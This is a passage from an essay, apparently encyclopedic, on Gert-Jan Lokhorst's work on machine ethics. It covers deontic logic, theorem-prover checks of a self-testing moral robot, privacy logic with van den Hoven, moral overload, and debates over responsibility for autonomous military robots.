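R and KR are undecidable, which means no program can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem. If a proof exists, a theorem prover will eventually find it. But some formulas that are not theorems have no finite countermodel, and for these the theorem prover and the countermodel generator both search forever. Lokhorst acknowledged that the monitor might then never decide, which "would be fatal for a robot on the battlefield or in a hospital", but said that this had not happened with his four formulas.

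Designers could avoid this risk by running the test in the laboratory and installing the winning logic, and the paper allows for checks at the design stage. But the robot would still have to use KR to work out its duties, and any of those questions might also go unanswered. A time limit would stop the search, but the designers would then have to decide what the robot should do when it has no answer. Lokhorst listed computational tractability among the topics for further work, and Stenseke (2024) later examined it for both minds and machines in *On the computational complexity of ethics*.

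### Is it meta-ethics?

A commenter on LessWrong called the paper "simple mechanized meta-logic" and not meta-ethics, but added that it resembles the traditional method of testing an ethical theory against accepted moral facts. Another asked what meta-ethical claims it made beyond some obvious requirements. He compared it to the practice Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised in his essay "Against Modal Logics" of packing everything confusing into operators such as "it is obligatory that" and then moving them around by deduction. Someone replied that the paper makes no meta-ethical claims and only shows how one could implement meta-ethics in a machine.

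I think "meta-logic" is the better name. Philosophers usually use "meta-ethics" to mean the study of what moral judgments are, whether they can be true and how anyone could know them. Frank and Klincewicz argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that these debates should inform any attempt to build an AI that makes moral judgments. Lokhorst's robot does not address these debates. The complaint about confusing operators is weaker, since one can find out that two rules conflict without knowing what obligation is.

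Lokhorst called the design "nothing but a 'proof of concept'" and thought a complete meta-ethical robot was still a long way off. But he showed that free, general-purpose programs could compare seven versions of a deontic logic with little human help.

### Later work with theorem provers

Lokhorst gave Prover9 a separate list of axioms for each logic. Researchers who use LogiKEy, a framework for ethical and legal reasoning, instead translate each logic into higher-order logic, a more expressive language that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can handle, so one set of tools works for all of them. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) deals with both "deep" translations, which treat formulas as objects to reason about, and "shallow" ones, which replace formulas directly with their meanings. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes the method's use in the classroom.

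The closest successor to Lokhorst's experiment is *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023), by Xavier Parent and Christoph Benzmüller. They used theorem provers to reason about deontic logics, including to check results that logicians had until then established with pen and paper. Their logics also handle the gentle murder better than Mally's principles do. In these logics, B is obligatory given A if B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. In the best worlds where Smith murders Jones, he does it gently. But no duty to murder follows, because there are better worlds where he murders no one.

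Swappable logic modules have also returned in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), but the reasoning examined there comes from a language model. The available modules include standard deontic logic and a logic of conditional obligation.

It is still hard to say which inferences a machine should accept. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell if one statement about duties follows from another. One sample question is whether "it is obligatory to mail a letter" entails "it is obligatory to mail a letter or to burn it". The correct answer in the benchmark is no, but the inference is valid in all seven of Lokhorst's systems, so the robot would get this question wrong whichever one it chose. Mailing the letter implies mailing or burning it, and by Mally's first principle, anything that an obligatory act implies is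 also obligatory.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) comes closer to examining the moral rules themselves. It formalises Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could will a maxim as a universal law. The operators apply to an action together with its purpose, so the logic can express that Karli may not make Jan a false promise in order to get travel money. Mally's O applies only to what is the case, so it cannot include the purpose.

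Lokhorst borrowed his method from computational metaphysics, a field that still pairs proofs with countermodels. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), on Kurt Gödel's ontological argument for the existence of God, checks every theorem in the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Lean and takes its countermodels from the program Nitpick. The author developed the Lean version with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In 2011 Lokhorst could prove that R avoids is-ought fallacies but doubted "whether the computer is clever enough to see this", a doubt that now looks out of date.

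## Work with Jeroen van den Hoven on designers and military robots

Lokhorst wrote much of his work on technology with Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher who was his colleague in Rotterdam and later in Delft, where van den Hoven became a professor. Van den Hoven studies the ethics of information technology, especially the moral choices of its designers. In his lecture slides *Engineering Ethics*, he lists algorithms, voting mechanisms and authorisation rules among the systems into which people build values. He says the key problem of the 21st century is "value sensitive design", which treats moral considerations as design requirements.

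Lokhorst and van den Hoven were publishing together by January 1990, when the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* printed their interview with Hector-Neri Castañeda, a Guatemalan-American philosopher who had written extensively about the logic of obligation. According to the headline, Castañeda knew hardly any Dutch philosophers, either before he came to the Netherlands or after. By his own account, Lokhorst wrote a chapter on psychosurgery a year later for a book that van den Hoven co-edited. In 2000 they and three colleagues wrote a report for a Dutch advisory council on the place of the humanities in the information society.

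### DEAL and SophoLab

In 2002 van den Hoven and Lokhorst presented DEAL, which combines deontic logic with epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge) and a logic of action. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they analysed what moral debates about information technology have in common, modelled it in DEAL and indicated how information systems could implement the model. The combination suits the subject because privacy disputes are usually about who ought to let whom know what.

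Suppose a hospital, h, has a patient with diabetes, and an insurer, i, would like to find out. Write d for "the patient has diabetes", K_i for "the insurer knows that" and [h: …] for "the hospital sees to it that". A logic with these operators can express the following duty:

O[h: ¬K_i d]

This reads "it is obligatory that the hospital sees to it that the insurer does not know that the patient has diabetes". Moving "not" to the front of the brackets gives a weaker duty, O¬[h: K_i d], which only forbids the hospital to inform the insurer. A hospital that tells nobody but leaves its database unprotected fulfils the weaker duty, but it breaks the stronger one if the insurer looks up the diagnosis.

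DEAL can show what a set of duties implies, but not which duties to accept. For that choice, van den Hoven's *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology* recommended wide reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles, judgments about cases and background theories until they fit together. He valued it partly because it is not presented as a "quasi-algorithmic" procedure for making moral decisions.

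Vincent Wiegel tried the logic out in software. In *Privacy, deontic epistemic action logic and software agents* (2005), Wiegel, van den Hoven and Lokhorst applied it to programs that handle personal information. A version of the paper became a chapter of Wiegel's doctoral thesis, which van den Hoven officially supervised. Lokhorst was the thesis's adviser and, according to a note at the front, also contributed substantially as a supervisor. Wiegel thanked him for keeping the project from growing to "undo-able dimensions".

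Wiegel's thesis, *SophoLab*, which he defended in May 2007, describes a computer laboratory for philosophy. The laboratory consists of an experimental method, the modelling language DEAL, and software in which many artificial agents interact. The privacy experiment concerned insurance. Another tested John Harsanyi's theory of utilitarianism on simulated voters. Some were act utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences, and others were rule utilitarians, who follow the rule that would have the best consequences. Wiegel could vary factors such as the cost of information. He argued that such experiments can count against a moral theory, since a theory that nobody can carry out as a procedure "cannot be a proper theory".

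Wiegel also concluded that combinations of modal logics are excellent for modelling the moral behaviour wanted from a machine, but "of little use" for implementing it. An engineer would therefore use DEAL to write a specification and build the agent by other means. Lokhorst's 2011 self-testing robot fits poorly with this advice, because it has to draw its moral conclusions from the logic itself.

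### Moral overload

Engineers often face more duties than they can fulfil. *Dilemma of Moral Overload*, a TU Delft page for an online lecture, describes the basic form of the problem as having a duty to do A and a duty to do B but being unable to do both.

When someone cannot fulfil two duties at once, the usual response is to weigh one against the other, but the outweighed duty does not disappear. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life still owes the other person an explanation. In "Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" (2012), van den Hoven, Lokhorst and their Delft colleague Ibo van de Poel looked instead at why the agent cannot do both. What an agent can do depends partly on the available technology, so an invention may make it possible to fulfil both duties. The conflict then goes away, although both duties remain.

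The Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the south-west of the Netherlands, is a good example. After the flood of 1953 the government planned to close it with a dam, which would have protected the people behind it but destroyed a tidal landscape and its mussel and oyster beds. Engineers instead built a barrier, completed in 1986, with 62 steel gates that stay open in ordinary weather and close in a storm. The barrier weakens the tides and the mudflats are eroding, but it comes much closer to meeting both duties than a dam or an open estuary would.

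The three philosophers derived from this a second-order duty to change the world so that people can meet all their obligations. PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), a course for practising engineers that includes the paper, describes it as a duty "to see to it that can be done what ought to be done". The duty gives engineers a reason to innovate even when they can't be blamed for the present conflict.

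One difficulty is that new options can also bring new duties. Before doctors could screen for a disease, nobody had to decide whom to screen, what to tell them or who should pay. An invention may therefore create more conflicts than it removes. This does not refute the paper, which claims only that technological progress *can* create moral progress, but judging whether it has done so requires counting the new conflicts as well as the old ones.

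Armed robots are a hard case of this kind. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) point out in *Lethal Military Robots* that a robot has no instinct of self-preservation, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier might shoot. Armed robots might therefore let an army protect both its own soldiers and civilians, but they may also leave nobody accountable for a wrongful killing.

### Who is responsible for a robot's war crime?

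The best-known argument for that conclusion comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify the attack. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without meeting this condition, he argued, treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He then considered three candidates for who might be responsible.

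The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. More importantly, an autonomous system learns from experience and may make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepts a risk by sending out the weapon, as when ordering artillery fire, but a shell does not choose its target. Sparrow argued that the more the weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for the choice.

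Finally, Sparrow thought we could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, which requires that it can suffer in a way that moves us. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

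Lokhorst and van den Hoven (2012) took up the same question in *Responsibility for military robots*, a chapter in the MIT Press collection *Robot Ethics*. The university's repository has only a record of the chapter, and other writers' accounts of it are short. According to a review of the collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the chapter gives an overview of responsibility and considers when responsibility could shift between the designers and the robot. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, cites it for the view that responsibility may lie with developers. Neither account explains how Lokhorst and van den Hoven argued for their position.

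Placing responsibility with developers makes obvious sense when a weapon malfunctions. In October 2007 a robotic gun in South Africa fired about five hundred explosive rounds by mistake, killing nine soldiers and injuring fourteen. Responsibility is harder to place when a weapon works as designed but has learned something its makers did not foresee. Following Marcus Schulzke, Royakkers and Olsthoorn reply to Sparrow that designers still limit what such a weapon can learn to do through its initial programming. They also draw on Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, who object in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* that people often treat a robot's autonomy as a black box, without looking at how its makers understand and create it.

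This is a good reply to the comparison with parents, who do not decide what their children will be able to learn. But it does not show that developers are to blame for every wrongful killing. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) compare the weapon to a bridge. Engineers have to build a bridge to a reasonable standard, not to withstand everything. If they met that standard and the bridge collapses after rainfall that occurs once in three hundred years, nobody is at fault. Similarly, a developer who has met a justified standard of reliability may be blameless when a robot kills the wrong people.

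Himmelreich's account of command offers the best answer to this problem. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order that would lead to it in all relevantly similar situations, and it would occur in none of them without that order. She usually does not control whether the robot bombs this particular column, because the same order might lead to a bombing on one day and not on another. But she does control whether there is a *risk* of such a bombing, since the risk exists only if she sends the robot out. Himmelreich argues that this control is enough to ground part of her responsibility.

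Simpson and Müller reach a similar conclusion from Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Sparrow thought that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians, because they are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda, is plainly responsible for the killings. They argue that giving a weapon to a person or robot that cannot use it competently is negligent.

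Developers are therefore responsible for defects and for the limits they set, and commanders for the risks they take. No single person is then guilty of the bombing in the way a human pilot would be. But Sparrow required only that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so the argument for a responsibility gap looks weaker than he thought.

### The lecture of 2013

On 13 February 2013, Lokhorst lectured on robots to the Dutch engineering society KIVI in Utrecht. KIVI had announced that the lecture would cover developments in modern logic that would help to settle who is responsible for an autonomous robot's misconduct, and that were clear enough to put into computer programs. The slides contain none of this logic, and their conclusions are mostly negative.

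Lokhorst (2013), in *Robotethiek en Robo-ethiek*, distinguished "robot ethics", ethical reasoning by robots, from "roboethics", ethical reasoning by people about robots. He began with the Prytaneion, a court in ancient Athens. If a stone or a piece of iron killed someone and nobody knew who had thrown it, the court tried the object and had it removed beyond the border. Plato proposed a similar law, with an exception for lightning. On the island of Thasos, a man flogged the statue of Theagenes, an Olympic champion he had hated, every night until it fell and killed him. The man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians threw it into the sea. When a famine followed, the oracle at Delphi reminded them of Theagenes. Fishermen caught the statue in their nets, and the islanders put it back and worshipped it.

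Lokhorst suggested several reasons for such trials, such as preventing a repetition, restoring the moral order and venting anger. He added that the practice survives in American law, where people can sue a ship. By then drones had killed thousands of people, and one might want to hold the drone responsible, or its designer, maker or operator, the commander, or the American government. He asked whether it was time to bring back the Prytaneion.

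He then turned to James Moor's classification of ethical machines. Moor had recommended explicit ethical agents as the model for robot ethics. Lokhorst said that nobody knows how to build one, because every major ethical theory resists programming:

| Theory | Lokhorst's objection |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism: judge acts by their consequences | Consequences have further consequences without end, so the calculation never stops. |
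| Utilitarianism: maximise happiness | What is happiness, how do we measure it, and how do we explain it to a robot? |
| Kant: follow rules that everyone could accept if all followed them | This takes a gigantic thought experiment, and "everyone could follow it" has no single meaning. |
| Prima facie duties: obey several duties, none of them absolute | The duties may conflict. |
| Aristotle: act virtuously | The virtues may conflict. |
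| Divine command: do what God orders | Commands may conflict, and different gods give different ones. |

His example for Kant's test was lying to protect a Jew in hiding. "Lie whenever it suits you" fails the test, but "lie to save someone from murderers" may pass it, so a robot would have to know which description of the act to test. The law does not help either, because the Geneva Conventions protect non-combatants but a soldier has to use common sense to recognise one.

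The first objection applies to people too, but they can still act on consequences by looking only a few steps ahead, and a programmer can make a robot do the same. Conflicting duties are a more serious problem, but a robot with a narrow task may need only a few priorities, not a complete moral theory. The objection about common sense is somewhat weaker than it was in 2013, because language models now apply words such as "non-combatant" without an exact definition, though that does not make them reliable in battle.

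Lokhorst thought implicit ethical agents, which act in accordance with moral rules without representing them, had better prospects. Designers could give them robot virtues such as courage, compassion and perseverance, and it would be clear who was responsible. But the designers would first have to specify their requirements exactly, and he thought the Geneva Conventions would have to become as clear as the rules of chess. This greatly reduces their advantage over explicit agents, since both face the problems of vague concepts and conflicting virtues.

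Full ethical agents, which can also justify their decisions, received less attention. Lokhorst remarked that a program can already imitate a "babble box" and mentioned one that generates French postmodern philosophy. He found it bizarre to explain a robot's conduct by its hopes and its fear of punishment, and compared this to saying that an automatic door is on strike.

His most surprising claim was that it is clear who is responsible when a robot is remote-controlled or autonomous, but not when it is semi-autonomous. For comparison, he cited two disasters in which both people and machines played a part: the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed 193 people, and the derailment of a high-speed train at Eschede, which killed 101. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, but he said that naming the problem does not solve it.

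He is right that shared control makes it hard to assign blame. But the slides do not explain why the autonomous case would be clear, or name the responsible party. Sparrow considered that case the most difficult, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn also find semi-autonomous robots easier, because by their definition a person has to approve each target. A robot that acts alone still has designers, a manufacturer and a commander, so the problem of many hands remains.

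Lokhorst concluded that explicit ethical agents are a mirage, that there should be no autonomous robots, and that trained military personnel who know the Geneva Conventions must stay "in the loop". He also concluded that people should practise roboethics instead of robot ethics, and that what matters most is the ethics of the designers, who should give robots the values we care about.

This differs sharply from the 2011 paper, although the slides list it as a source. In that paper he proposed an explicit ethical agent that checks its own moral logic. Both works start from the observation that moral rules may be inconsistent or incomplete, but in the paper this is a reason to automate more of the reasoning, and in the lecture it is a reason to leave the reasoning to people. Designers could still use the theorem provers from the earlier proposal to check their requirements before they build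 anything.

### Keeping a human in the loop

Lokhorst's demand for a human in the loop is hard to reconcile with his claim about semi-autonomous robots. If a machine selects a target and a soldier approves it, they share control, which is the case where he found responsibility unclear. He could avoid the conflict by allowing only remote control, but then the human does much more than stay in the loop.

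Sparrow had already discussed human approval in 2007. He agreed that it would solve the problem in the short to medium term, but expected armies to give it up. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its operator. Once one country does without human approval, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Approval may also mean little if a pilot has only seconds to decide and relies on a computer to tell friend from foe.

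Van den Hoven later worked with Filippo Santoni de Sio on a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Himmelreich says their account requires the weapon itself to respond to moral reasons, while Himmelreich's own account requires only that outcomes depend on the commander's orders. A weapon might meet the stricter standard as Lokhorst's implicit agents would, without representing any moral rules.

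Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but by late 2026 there was still no treaty specifically on them. An expert group has worked on elements of a possible agreement without settling whether it would be legally binding. The United States has preferred non-binding measures, and Russia has resisted binding rules.
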